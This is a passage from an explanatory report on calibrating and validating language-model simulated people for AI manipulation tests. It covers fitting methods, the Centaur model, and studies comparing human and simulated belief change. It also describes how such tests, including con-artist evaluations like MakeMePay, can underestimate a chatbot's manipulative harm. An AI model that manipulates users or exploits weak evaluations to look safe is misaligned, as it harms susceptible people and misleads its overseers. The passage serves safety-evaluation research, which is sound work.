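Knowing who is susceptible is harder still, because it means predicting how an effect differs between people. Simulated participants reproduced only 27% of such interaction effects in the media research and at most 63% in the study by Cui and colleagues. Human replications also often fail to reproduce interactions, which need larger samples, so the models are only partly responsible for these low rates. But a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot endangers lonely teenagers more than other users needs simulated participants that can reproduce interactions. Studies that track how people and models revise a belief during an argument test that ability more directly than surveys can.

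## Calibration: fitting simulated people to human data

Simulated participants overreact to what they read and differ too little from one another. Even if calibration might correct both faults, very different simulators can match the same human data and still give different estimates, in a manipulation test, of how many people a system harms.

### How modellers calibrate a simulation

In a very simple simulator of persuasion, simulated people rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot, and then rate their belief again. The modeller first chooses the parameters, which are the settings that calibration may change. This simulator's two parameters are *p*, the share of people the chatbot can sway, and *d*, the number of points each of those people's ratings moves. Everyone else's rating stays the same.

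The modeller then chooses summary statistics, a few numbers that describe the human data, such as the average change. These are easier to match than thousands of individual answers, but calibration ignores whatever they leave out. The modeller runs the simulator with trial values of *p* and *d*, computes the same statistics from the output, and measures how far they are from the human ones. The modeller repeats this with other values until the distance stops shrinking. Finally, the modeller tests the chosen values on human data held back from the fitting, because settings can fit the quirks of one data set.

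A standard version of this procedure is simulated minimum distance. The modeller looks for the settings *θ* that make the following sum as small as possible:

*D*(*θ*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ × (*m*ₖ − *s*ₖ(*θ*))²

Here *m*ₖ is the *k*-th summary statistic in the human data, *s*ₖ(*θ*) is the same statistic averaged over many runs of the simulator with settings *θ*, and *w*ₖ is the weight the modeller gives it. Statistics estimated precisely from the human sample usually get more weight. The general formula uses a matrix in place of the weights, to allow for statistics that rise and fall together. Suppose the only statistic is the average change, with a weight of 1, and real people moved 3 points on average. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 10, the simulated average is 5 points and the distance is (3 − 5)² = 4. Lowering *p* to 0.3 brings the simulated average to 3 points and the distance to 0.

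Approximate Bayesian computation produces a range of parameter settings, rather than the single best one that simulated minimum distance gives. The modeller decides which values of each parameter are plausible, draws a combination at random, runs the simulator, and keeps the combination only if the output is close enough to the human data. After many thousands of draws, the combinations kept show which settings are consistent with the data and which of those are more probable. The method suits simulations because it doesn't need a formula for the probability of the data, and such a formula is usually impossible to write down. The modeller still has to choose the threshold for "close enough", since a loose one keeps settings that fit badly and a very strict one rejects almost every draw.

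### Two simulators with the same average

Suppose people in an experiment moved 3 points towards the persuader on average. In simulator A, everyone moves 3 points. In simulator B, one person in five moves 15 points and the rest do not move. Both match the human average, but nobody in A moves more than 10 points, while 20% of people in B do.

Suppose the chatbot disparages a prescribed medicine, and people stop taking it once their trust drops by more than 10 points. Simulator A would predict that none of 1,000 users stop, while simulator B would predict that 200 do. A tester who had checked only the average would have no reason to prefer either prediction.

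This is equifinality, which also affects Schelling's model of segregation. A and B are two settings of the simple simulator above (*p* = 1 with *d* = 3, and *p* = 0.2 with *d* = 15), and every other pair whose product is 3 fits just as well. Approximate Bayesian computation would keep pairs all along the curve *p* × *d* = 3. The share of people who move by more than 10 points varies across these pairs from 0% to just under 30%, so the average barely narrows down the number of people at risk. Simulated minimum distance would return only one pair and would not show this range.

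A second summary statistic, the standard deviation of the changes, distinguishes A from B, because it is 0 in A and 6 in B. If it is 6 among real people, only *p* = 0.2 with *d* = 15 matches both the average and the standard deviation. Holding back half the participants doesn't distinguish A from B, because the average change would be about 3 points in both halves.

But this holds only if people fall into two types. If their changes instead followed a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation, 12% of people would move more than 10 points toward the persuader instead of 20%, and 31% would move away. If the decision depends on how many people move a long way, the modeller has to fit that share as well. The share also has to come from an experiment with a control group, to exclude changes that would have happened anyway.

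### What testers can adjust in a language model

A language model has no settings like *p* and *d*. Testers can change its prompt, persona, memory (what it sees of earlier conversations or of a person's life story) and temperature (how random its word choices are), or they can fine-tune it. Its tendency to give in to an argument depends on billions of weights that nobody can interpret the way they can interpret *p* and *d*. A tester can write "you are hard to persuade" in the prompt, but has to run the model to find out by how many points that changes the result.

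Some of these adjustments can also produce the right number for the wrong reason. Raising the temperature can bring the spread of answers up to the human level, but it does so by adding noise, so the same simulated person may give in on one run and resist on the next. Real people differ in lasting ways, and someone who falls for a scam on Monday is probably at more risk on Tuesday than their neighbour. It takes several runs of each persona to tell noise from lasting differences.

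Few researchers have calibrated simulated people in the modellers' sense, by fitting them to human data. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which several language models interact to reproduce human social behaviour. Fifteen relied solely on subjective checks, such as asking raters whether the behaviour seemed believable, and some used a language model as the rater. About half included an objective comparison with outside evidence. Nearly all used a model without fine-tuning it, so "calibration" meant rewriting the prompt, usually to make the output look more plausible.

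Larooij and Törnberg judged the studies by whether the check tested what the simulation was supposed to explain, whether it used human data, and whether the result held over repeated runs. Most studies reported a single run. A check can also be objective but irrelevant. In a simulation of how a social media algorithm affects its users, for example, human-sounding posts are weak evidence that the simulated users share posts as people would. A mark in MakeMePay could likewise write exactly like a person but give away money far more easily than a person would.

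Cost is one reason researchers skip these checks. In the review's example, 100 simulated people interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 model calls and cost $5 with a very cheap model in June 2025. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With a more capable model at $100 per run, the same runs would cost $100,000 (the review gives half a million, which doesn't match its own prices). Cost is a weaker reason to skip the checks in manipulation tests, because they simulate conversations rather than whole societies. The same 100,000 calls would be enough for 10,000 conversations in which the simulated person replies ten times.

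### Fitting a mixture of prompts

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, show what calibrating prompts can look like. They write a set of candidate prompts, record how the model answers under each, and look for the mixture that comes closest to the human answers:

minimise *d*(*P*, Σ *w*ᵢ*P*ᵢ), where the weights *w*ᵢ are at least 0 and add up to 1

*P* is the distribution of human answers, *P*ᵢ is the distribution the model produces under prompt *i*, and *d* measures the distance between distributions. This method is close to simulated minimum distance, with the shares of the prompts as the parameters.

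The researchers tested the method on the 11–20 game. Without special instructions, GPT-4o picked 19 in 87% of 1,000 plays, compared with 12% of the 108 students in the original experiment. The researchers then wrote ten prompts, most of which describe people who think different numbers of steps ahead about their opponent's choice. In the best mixture of these prompts, 47% of the simulated players thought one to three steps ahead, 34% varied between zero and five, and most of the rest picked low numbers at random. The distance from the human answers, measured by a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions, fell from 2.7 to 0.3.

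Manning and Horton also matched the students' answers perfectly without simulating any strategic reasoning, by using a mixture of ten prompts of the form "You always pick 17", one for each number. An ordinary test on held-back students would not have exposed the problem, because those students were playing the same game. The researchers therefore tested both mixtures on two variants with different payoffs, in which real players shift towards higher numbers. The mixture of strategic thinkers also shifted, and its distance from the human answers was 84% and 71% smaller than that of the baseline, the model without special instructions. The mixture of players who always picked the same number could not shift, and it did worse than the baseline on both variants.

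The researchers then tested the strategic mixture on games nobody had played before, so the model also could not have memorised the results. They defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the bonus and the rules for earning it. They drew 1,500 of these at random and had 4,500 people play one each. The simulated players had been built months earlier from the students' answers to a single game. In the average new game, they assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as the model without special instructions. They also beat two standard theories of strategic play, by factors of 1.38 and 1.48. Because the 1,500 games were a random sample, these comparisons hold for the whole family, within a known margin of error.

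A tester could copy this design by defining a family of conversations that differ in topic, tactic and stakes, then running a random sample of them with real people. The result would apply only to that family, and it would show that one simulator predicts people better than another, not that it predicts them well. The method also needs a good theory to write into the prompts. Economists have studied strategic thinking in number games for decades, but it is much less clear which ten prompts would describe how people respond to flattery or false urgency.

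Human data from one setting can fit more than one mix of simulated people, as the UK AI Security Institute's three marks for Make Me Pay illustrate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guarded mark never pays, a default mark pays half the time, a generous mark always pays, and real people pay 20% of the time. A population of 60% guarded and 40% default marks matches the human rate, and so does one of 80% guarded and 20% generous marks. If a new con artist raises only the default mark's rate, from 50% to 75%, the predicted payment rate rises to 30% in the first population and stays at 20% in the second. Human data on a second con artist could therefore help distinguish the two populations.

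### Bad settings or a bad design

When a simulator doesn't match the human data, the tester has to decide whether to keep adjusting it or rebuild it. In *Model Capacity Frontier*, Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026) propose a way to decide. They separate a simulator's architecture (its mechanisms and the actions open to its simulated people) from its configuration (the numbers tuned within that architecture). They run many configurations, all within limits justified by earlier research or separate measurements, and score how well each one reproduces several patterns in the human data. A configuration is on the frontier if no other does at least as well on every pattern and better on at least one. If even the configurations on the frontier are far from the human data, more tuning will probably not help.

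They tried this on a crowd of about 12,300 people leaving a graduation ceremony in a football stadium, which they filmed in 2025 and 2026. A conventional simulator sent everyone to the nearest exit after a short delay. Its error in walking direction was between 1.15 and 1.47 in all 512 configurations, on a scale where 1 means walking at a right angle to the real crowd and 2 means walking the opposite way. The configurations varied delays and walking behaviour, but all of them sent people to the nearest exit, so none could correct the error.

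Zhao and colleagues then let a language model, GPT-6 Luna, choose the destinations. The lowest error in direction fell to 0.82, but the error in the number of people in the filmed area over time rose in 15 of the 16 configurations they compared. In the old simulator, people had stayed in the area partly because the nearest exits were congested, whereas real families had stayed to meet their graduates and take photographs. The old simulator had matched the data for the wrong reason, which the researchers discovered only after correcting a different mistake. When they gave the simulated people the option of gathering somewhere before leaving, the error in numbers fell in all 16 configurations.

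The researchers list three signs that the architecture is at fault: the best configurations are at the limit of what is plausible, the error hardly changes when the settings do, or the simulated people have no way to do what real people did. They call these diagnostics, not proofs. Their evidence comes from one venue, and they ran each configuration that used the language model only once. They plan a test on a new event in 2027.

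A missing action is the sign most likely to appear in manipulation tests. The mark in MakeMePay can do little except answer the con artist, whereas a real target can close the chat, wait a day or call a relative. If people escape manipulation largely in these ways, a tester could still find a persona that pays as often as people do, but it would be resisting by some other means. Its payment rate could then differ from people's when the con artist says that the offer expires in ten minutes, because that tactic works by keeping people from waiting or asking someone else.

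### Centaur, a model fitted to ten million choices

Fine-tuning is the most thorough way to calibrate a language model because it changes the model's weights. The largest attempt so far is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), the *Nature* article presenting Centaur, reports training data of more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, identifies the training technique as quantised low-rank adaptation, though, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a comparatively small number of added ones.

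The distance this training reduces is the negative log-likelihood of each human choice, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that choice. It is 0.22 when *p* is 80% and 2.3 when *p* is 10%. By this measure Centaur fits very well. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, another critique, acknowledges that the model predicts people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, an earlier version of the *Nature* article, tested the model on participants left out of the training data and reported that its simulated behaviour matched both the average and the spread of the human population.

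Predicting a person's next choice from their real earlier choices is easier than simulating their behavior from start to finish. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds switch after 50 rounds. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice is usually right, because players mostly repeat themselves. But when the same rule plays the game by itself, it keeps choosing one option even after the odds switch.

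Centaur showed a milder form of this weakness. It predicted choices in the game better than the original Llama model did, but when it played by itself it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs not at all. Llama came closer to the expected pattern. The comparison data for this game came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people, but Namazova and colleagues found the same gap between prediction and play in a second task that used human data. People explore unfamiliar options more when they have many rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur predicted individual human choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own play did not show this effect, even though it was trained on the task. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it did worse than a specialised model at both prediction and play.

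In a manipulation test, the simulated person writes all its own replies, and each one becomes part of the conversation it responds to next, so a small early error can grow. If it concedes a point in the second turn that a real person would have disputed, the rest of the conversation proceeds from that concession. A simulator that predicts the next reply well in transcripts of real conversations could therefore still fail to act like a real person over a whole conversation.

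There is also evidence that Centaur's fit comes partly from patterns in people's answers rather than from understanding the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took four tasks on which Centaur had done best and deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to output the letter J every time. A participant who followed that instruction would have behaved nothing like the people in the data. Centaur still predicted the human choices better than specialised cognitive models did on all four tasks, and on two of them even when everything except the sequence of choices was removed. It was more accurate with the original instructions, so it did use them, but Liu and Ding conclude that it relies heavily on statistical patterns in the answers, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate. A simulated person that relies on such patterns could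 predict how much people change their minds in familiar experiments while making little use of what the persuader says, which is what a manipulation test varies.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur on more than its usual measure of success. Its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. These differences matter more for Centaur as a theory of the mind than as a stand-in for participants. Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything, as long as it behaves as people do.

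Centaur may already be good enough to suggest ideas. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), it supplied 25 simulated participants for each of fifty experiments, and AI agents developed theories from the results. The researchers then tested the theories against ten experiments with real people and found that theories from simulated data can carry over to humans.

### What a manipulation simulator would have to fit

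A calibrated simulator for manipulation tests would need human data from conversations like the ones it is meant to simulate, beginning with people's real starting beliefs. At a minimum, the data must show how much each participant's beliefs changed, both in a group that talked to the AI and in a control group that did not. Google DeepMind's experiments with human participants are the closest match among the studies described so far, because they measured both the AI's tactics and the changes in people's beliefs and actions. Park and colleagues' repeated survey shows how often answers change on their own, which is part of what a control group would measure.

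The data would also have to cover several persuaders and tactics, including honest argument. A simulated listener that is too agreeable can match the human response to one persuader by chance, but is much less likely to match the responses to six. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiment, training made the simulated listeners much harder to persuade, which shows that developers can adjust susceptibility. To decide how far to adjust it, they need to know how susceptible real people are, on average, in the same conversations.

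Decisions with real stakes are harder to obtain. Interviews and survey answers did not help Park and colleagues' simulations predict choices about real money, so they can't replace records of those decisions. Experimenters can pay participants and let them lose some of the payment, but they can't ethically let a chatbot talk participants out of their savings. Fraud records include such losses, but they mostly describe people who were deceived and reported it. A simulator also has to learn from people who received the same message and ignored it.

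Data are scarcest on the few people who are most susceptible to manipulation. If a system seriously affects one person in 100, an experiment with 300 participants will typically include about three of them, and has about a 5% chance of including none. Three cases are too few to fit a simulation to. Researchers also often exclude the people they would most expect to be susceptible, such as children or people in a mental health crisis, to protect them. Testers with a small human sample may do better to run the simulation first and then use the sample to adjust the results, though having only three such people limits that approach too.

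## Pattern-oriented validation: do simulated people change their minds as real people do?

A simulator can match the human data used to calibrate it and still be wrong about other behavior. Ecologists have the same problem with simulated animals and plants, so they check a simulation against several kinds of observation at once. Several studies from 2026 compare how people and language models revise their beliefs, so testers can now check simulated people in a similar way.

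### How the method works

Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) turned this remedy into a general method in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*. A pattern is any regularity in the observations, however rough. The modeller lists several patterns at different levels, from the behaviour of individuals to that of the whole population, and writes competing versions of the model. The modeller rejects any version that fails to reproduce even one of these patterns. The remaining versions must then predict further patterns that were not used to build or select them.

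Steven Railsback, who co-wrote the paper, had already worked through such a case with Bret Harvey. To study how trout choose their place in a stream, they listed six patterns that biologists had observed. For example, dominant fish take the best feeding spots, trout move to calmer water during floods, and hungry trout accept more dangerous places. The simulated fish followed one of three rules. They went where they would grow fastest, where they were safest, or where they had the best chance of both surviving and growing large enough to breed. All three rules are plausible, but only the last reproduced all six patterns.

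None of the six patterns is strong evidence alone, because many wrong models would also make trout move when the water rises. Together, they rule out many more wrong models. If a wrong model has an even chance of showing each pattern by luck, and the patterns are independent, its chance of showing all six is 1 in 64. A single precise measurement that one wrong model in 20 could match would let through about three times as many. It is also easier to tune a model to match one number than six patterns, because a setting that improves one pattern may make others worse.

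For a model of belief change, the patterns could include how many people keep their opinion, how far the others move, which arguments move them and how long the change lasts. The method is harder to apply to language models. Rejecting a version of the trout model means rejecting a written rule. A language model has no such rule, as *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of language models in social simulation, points out. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) uses the term "phenomenal" for simulations that reproduce a pattern without explaining its cause. A tester can still reject a particular combination of model, prompt and persona. But a simulator that gets familiar patterns right for unknown reasons may fail with an unfamiliar persuader, so the patterns held back for the final check matter even more.

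### 391 people and their simulated counterparts

The most detailed comparison so far covers a single step: someone reads a few arguments and then states their opinion again. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recruited 391 people who were representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants rated their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On each topic, they read three comments from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. They then rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 pairs of before-and-after ratings.

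Six language models then played every participant. Each prompt contained the participant's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and real starting belief, along with the same three comments.

The main test checked whether each model was biased, meaning that its simulated final ratings were too high or too low on average. For each participant and topic, the researchers subtracted the simulated final rating from the real one, then averaged the differences. If a model has no bias, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The researchers therefore flipped the signs at random many times and counted how often the average was at least as far from zero as the observed average. That share is *p* in the table. Because they tested six models, they called a model biased only if *p* was below 0.0083, instead of the usual 0.05.

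| Model | Average difference (real minus simulated) | *p* | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.90 |

Only Llama 3.3 was biased by this standard. But the models rank quite differently by the average size of their errors, shown in the last column. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average difference. If a simulation rates one participant a point too high and another a point too low, the average difference is 0 but the average size of the error is 1. GPT-5 Mini missed people's final ratings by 0.82 points on average, most of the distance between "neutral" and "agree",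 but its overestimates and underestimates almost completely cancelled out.

A tester who needs only the average effect could accept such errors if they also cancelled out in the tester's own study, but they might not. When Pohl and colleagues split the data by topic and by set of comments, they found differences between people and models that had cancelled out in the full sample. A safety test on a single topic could therefore be biased even if it used a model that had passed the overall test. Failing to find a bias also doesn't prove that there is none, and GPT-5.2 would have counted as biased at the usual threshold.

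The models did worse on patterns other than the average. All six produced a distribution of final beliefs that differed from the human one. They put too many simulated participants at the neutral point and too few at the extremes, though Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini were partial exceptions. Real participants were far more likely to keep their original rating, but those who changed it tended to move further than the simulated ones, who often shifted by a single point. Because so many simulated participants moved, their average change was still slightly larger than the human one.

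As in the medicine example, a manipulation test with simulated people like these would find mild influence on many people and miss the few who change their minds drastically. Telling the simulated people to be more stubborn would probably not help, because it would reduce the large changes along with the small ones.

Removing the demographic details, the personality scores or both from three models' persona prompts didn't consistently make the simulations more or less accurate. Among real participants, starting belief, topic and familiarity with the topic predicted how beliefs changed, while personality and nearly all demographic traits did not. Yet the simulated changes varied with the persona's agreeableness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, and with its ethnicity and education in GPT-5.2. A tester who uses such details to vary the personas may therefore create groups that seem especially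 easy to manipulate but have no real counterpart.

Pohl and colleagues tested 18 more models and found that newer and larger ones were not reliably better. Individual errors generally shrank with model size, but bias did not consistently change with it. Some models' training data may also have included the public comments and users' reactions to them, which would make the simulations look more human than they are.

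### Starting beliefs and simulation drift

Five of the six models passed the main test, but only when they were given each participant's prior beliefs. When Pohl and colleagues had the models generate those beliefs from the rest of the persona, all six produced unrealistic distributions, again with too few strong opinions. After the models revised these generated beliefs in response to the comments, the final ratings from all six were biased.

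In a longer simulation, each round after the first starts from beliefs that the model produced in the previous one. Even if the first round uses real beliefs, later ones may become increasingly artificial, until the simulation is outside the conditions in which it was accurate. Pohl and colleagues call this simulation drift. They tested only one round, so they predict drift from their results but have not measured it.

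Most manipulation tests last several turns, which exposes them to drift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model pulls every belief 10% closer to neutral in each turn, whatever the chatbot writes. After ten turns, someone who started at 2 would be at 0.7, and a tester would wrongly credit the chatbot with a large change. The differences between simulated people would shrink too. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* proposes an index for this:

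*DHI*(*t*) = 1 − Var(*X*ₜ) / Var(*X*₀)

Var(*X*ₜ) is the variance of the simulated people's beliefs after *t* steps, and Var(*X*₀) is the variance at the start. The index is 0 if people differ as much as they did at the start and 1 if they all hold the same belief. In the invented example it reaches 0.88. Real persuasion can also bring beliefs closer together, so the index needs a baseline, such as a control group of simulated people who spend the same ten turns chatting about an unrelated subject. If their beliefs also move towards neutral, the chatbot is not the cause.

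### Which arguments change a mind

A simulated person should also respond to the arguments that real people respond to. Pohl and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient to compare how people and models ranked the three comments. The coefficient measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The six models' averages ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, about what random rankings would produce. People disagreed considerably about which comments were convincing, so no single ranking could match them all, yet the models tended to favour the same comments whichever persona they played.

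*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found a similar weakness in real discussions from the same forum. Users of r/changemyview award a mark called a delta to a reply that has changed their view. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had earned a delta and one to the same post that had not. Eight models took the role of the post's author and decided whether each reply had changed their mind. They were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, while guessing would be wrong half the time. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, with GPT-5.5 highest. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

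Models with similar total error rates made opposite kinds of errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was too easy to convince. It wrongly accepted a reply in 38% of cases and wrongly rejected one in 8% of cases. Most of GLM-4.7's errors were wrong rejections. In another version of the test, the models acted as outside observers and predicted whether the reply would convince the author. All eight became more resistant. Gemini's wrong acceptances fell to 9% and its wrong rejections rose to 38%. Its total error rate stayed about the same, so the new prompt made it harder to convince but no more accurate.

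The models also responded to different features of the replies. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people, while those that stayed close to the original post were more likely to persuade models. Purely emotional replies, which made up only 1% of the sample, persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%. Models gave more weight than people did to authority and personal experience. If these differences also hold in manipulation tests, a system that exploits fear or pity would look safer than it is, and one that invents expert support would look more dangerous than it is.

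This evidence is limited because the models had no information about the authors beyond their posts, and because forum users who ask others to change their minds are not typical targets of manipulation. Some replies without a delta may also have persuaded the author later in the discussion, in which case the models made fewer errors than were counted.

### Following the group

People adjust their beliefs to those of others, and most language models do so too readily. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models play 341 participants from an earlier experiment, using personas based on the participants' demographics and personality. In each of three rounds, the participants rated a true or false statement about immigration or about oil and fuel. They then saw other people's ratings, could revise their own, and chose whom to follow in later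 rounds.

The researchers measured social influence as the correlation between how far a participant's first rating was from the average rating they saw and how much they then changed their own. This correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55 for the most conformist model. The simulated participants also changed their beliefs more than the real ones did, and their changes only weakly matched those of the individuals they represented.

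Some of the difference could come from the starting point, because the models revised ratings they had generated themselves. Those ratings were often unrealistic, and even the best model's first ratings correlated with the participants' at only 0.31. The models that reason before answering tended to disagree with the statements, two thirds of which were false. Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better at recognising the falsehoods. This is a problem for testing manipulation by misinformation, because the simulated person has to be able to believe something that the underlying model recognises as false.

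The models came closer to people in choosing whom to follow. The people they picked held much the same views as the people real participants had picked. But people tend to follow others who think as they do, and seven of the nine models with usable results showed this tendency less strongly than the real participants. All 12 models tested were open models that the researchers could run themselves. Closed models may do better, although the larger models in this study did not always beat the smaller ones.

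Simulated one-to-one persuasion can also shift beliefs too much. *Green Bots versus Red Bots* (Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,080 structured dialogues between simulated people with different personalities to test various rhetorical strategies. The results followed the patterns theory predicts, but beliefs shifted more than in human comparison data. Checking only whether the expected patterns appear would therefore miss the error in the size of the change. The larger shifts are compatible with the findings of Pohl and colleagues, whose simulated participants made smaller individual moves but changed slightly more on average.

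### A simulated person with explicit beliefs

One response to these failures is to have something other than the language model decide whether a simulated person's belief changes. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) first recorded how real people's beliefs moved during a conversation. GPT-5 argued with each participant, who rated their belief in the disputed claim after every message. The participants fell into two groups of similar size. On a scale from 0 to 1, one group ended 0.04 closer to GPT-5's position. The other moved sharply toward it at first, then drifted partly back, and ended 0.44 closer.

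The simulated person stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of probabilities linked so that a change in one affects the others. One probability is for the disputed claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", and three or four more are for related beliefs, such as that short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each of the persuader's messages into separate arguments and estimates which beliefs each argument affects, in which direction and how strongly. A fixed rule then adjusts the probabilities, giving more weight to logic, emotion or authority depending on which the simulated person responds to. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

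Moore and colleagues compared this belief-tracing design with two simpler ones, an ordinary prompted model and a prompted model that was given a description of the network but not the updating rule. They exposed all three to a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. Repetition moved the two simpler versions more than GPT-5's arguments did, by 0.08 and 0.10, and moved the belief-tracing version 0.07 less than the arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments left the ordinary model's belief at 0.03, while repetition raised it to 0.92. Among six persuaders, the repetitive one ranked first or second against the simpler versions and last against the belief-tracing one.

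The second of the simpler versions had the same information about related beliefs, so the improvement probably came from the updating procedure. However, Moore and colleagues did not try the repetitive persuader on people. People would very plausibly resist it, but this is an assumption.

Direct comparisons with people are less conclusive. A language model rated transcripts for human-likeness on a 100-point scale. It gave the belief-tracing version 81, real people 80, and the two simpler versions 65 and 64. The similar scores for the belief-tracing version and real people could mean that the simulation is very good or that the judge is poor at telling them apart.

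In another test, the researchers compared the simulators' beliefs after a conversation with those of real participants who had started from similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the belief-tracing version and 0.145 for each of the other two. The researchers regard this as a pilot result because the differences are small and the data cover only one claim. Using one real participant to predict another gave a larger error, 0.151. This doesn't show that the simulators are more human than people, because a prediction near the middle of a group is usually closer to a random member than another random member is.

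The design is limited in practice because someone has to build a network for every claim, and because the simulated person doesn't represent trust or threats to its identity, both of which matter in manipulation. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a simulated person that includes more of these factors. It has one of four kinds of resistance, such as resistance to arguments that threaten its identity or to any sense of pressure, and its rules persist from turn to turn. The paper argues that ordinary role-play prompts can't reliably produce resistance that builds up during a conversation. Written rules also restore an advantage of the trout model, which is that a modeller can trace a failed pattern to a rule and change it.

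### Patterns a manipulation simulator should reproduce

How people react to a persuader depends on what they believed beforehand. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders ranging from crowd workers to champion debaters. The AI systems' advantage was 8.7 percentage points among people with low initial agreement (25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those with high initial agreement (75th percentile). People who already agreed had less room to increase their agreement, which may explain part of the difference. Pohl and colleagues found that starting beliefs predicted how much people changed, but did not test whether the relationship was equally strong in the simulations.

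In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human persuader. Matching real people is difficult for a simulator because the same simulated person should usually keep its opinion after reading three Reddit comments but quite often change it after talking to a strong AI persuader. Making it stubborn enough to resist the comments could make it too stubborn with the AI, so that a dangerous system would look safe.

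Changes of belief can also fade. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to chatbots built around particular moral principles. After two weeks, participants whose chatbot favoured fixed moral duties had moved partway back towards their original views. Those whose chatbot judged actions by their consequences showed no significant return.

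Testers could tell a simulated person that two weeks have passed and ask for its opinion again, but they would need to determine whether any change came from the chatbot's influence fading or from the persona fading. In *Stable Personas* (2026), language models rated how strongly simulated people expressed their assigned personas. Between turns 6 and 18, the ratings fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale for pronounced personas and hardly changed for mild ones. If stubbornness faded in the same way, it would look as though the chatbot had gradually overcome the person's resistance.

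The table gives the results for prompted language models. "Passed" means that a study looked for a difference from people and found none.

| Pattern | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief after reading arguments, given real starting beliefs | Passed by five of six models | Pohl and colleagues |
| Distribution of starting beliefs | Failed by all six models in one study and ten of 12 in the other | Pohl and colleagues; Proma and colleagues |
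| Share of people who do not move | Failed: too few keep their opinion | Pohl and colleagues |
| Size of the largest moves | Failed: too few large moves | Pohl and colleagues |
| Which arguments persuade | Failed | Pohl and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Influence of other people's opinions | Failed by most models: too strong | Proma and colleagues |
| Dependence of change on starting belief | Untested | Human pattern: Hackenburg and colleagues |
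| Decay over time | Untested | Human pattern: *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* |
| Differences between topics | Failed: errors vary by topic | Pohl and colleagues |
| Differences between countries | Untested | Human pattern: Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation |

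## Docking: do different simulators give the same answer?

Docking compares the answers of two separately built simulators. Unlike pattern tests, it doesn't need human data, which testers often lack for the situation they care about. If the answers differ, at least one simulator is wrong about people. If they match, both could still be wrong in the same way, particularly if both are language models that learned from much the same text.

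### The first docking

The term "docking" comes from spacecraft. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) asked whether a result from Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads would reappear in a simulation that different people had built for a different purpose. In Axelrod's model, villages sit on a square grid, and each has several cultural features, such as dress or language. At each step, the program picks a village, one of its neighbours and one feature at random. If the two villages match on that feature, the first village copies another feature from its neighbour. Neighbours therefore influence each other more often the more similar they are, and never if they have nothing in common. The run stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or has nothing in common, and the outcome is the number of distinct cultural regions that remain.

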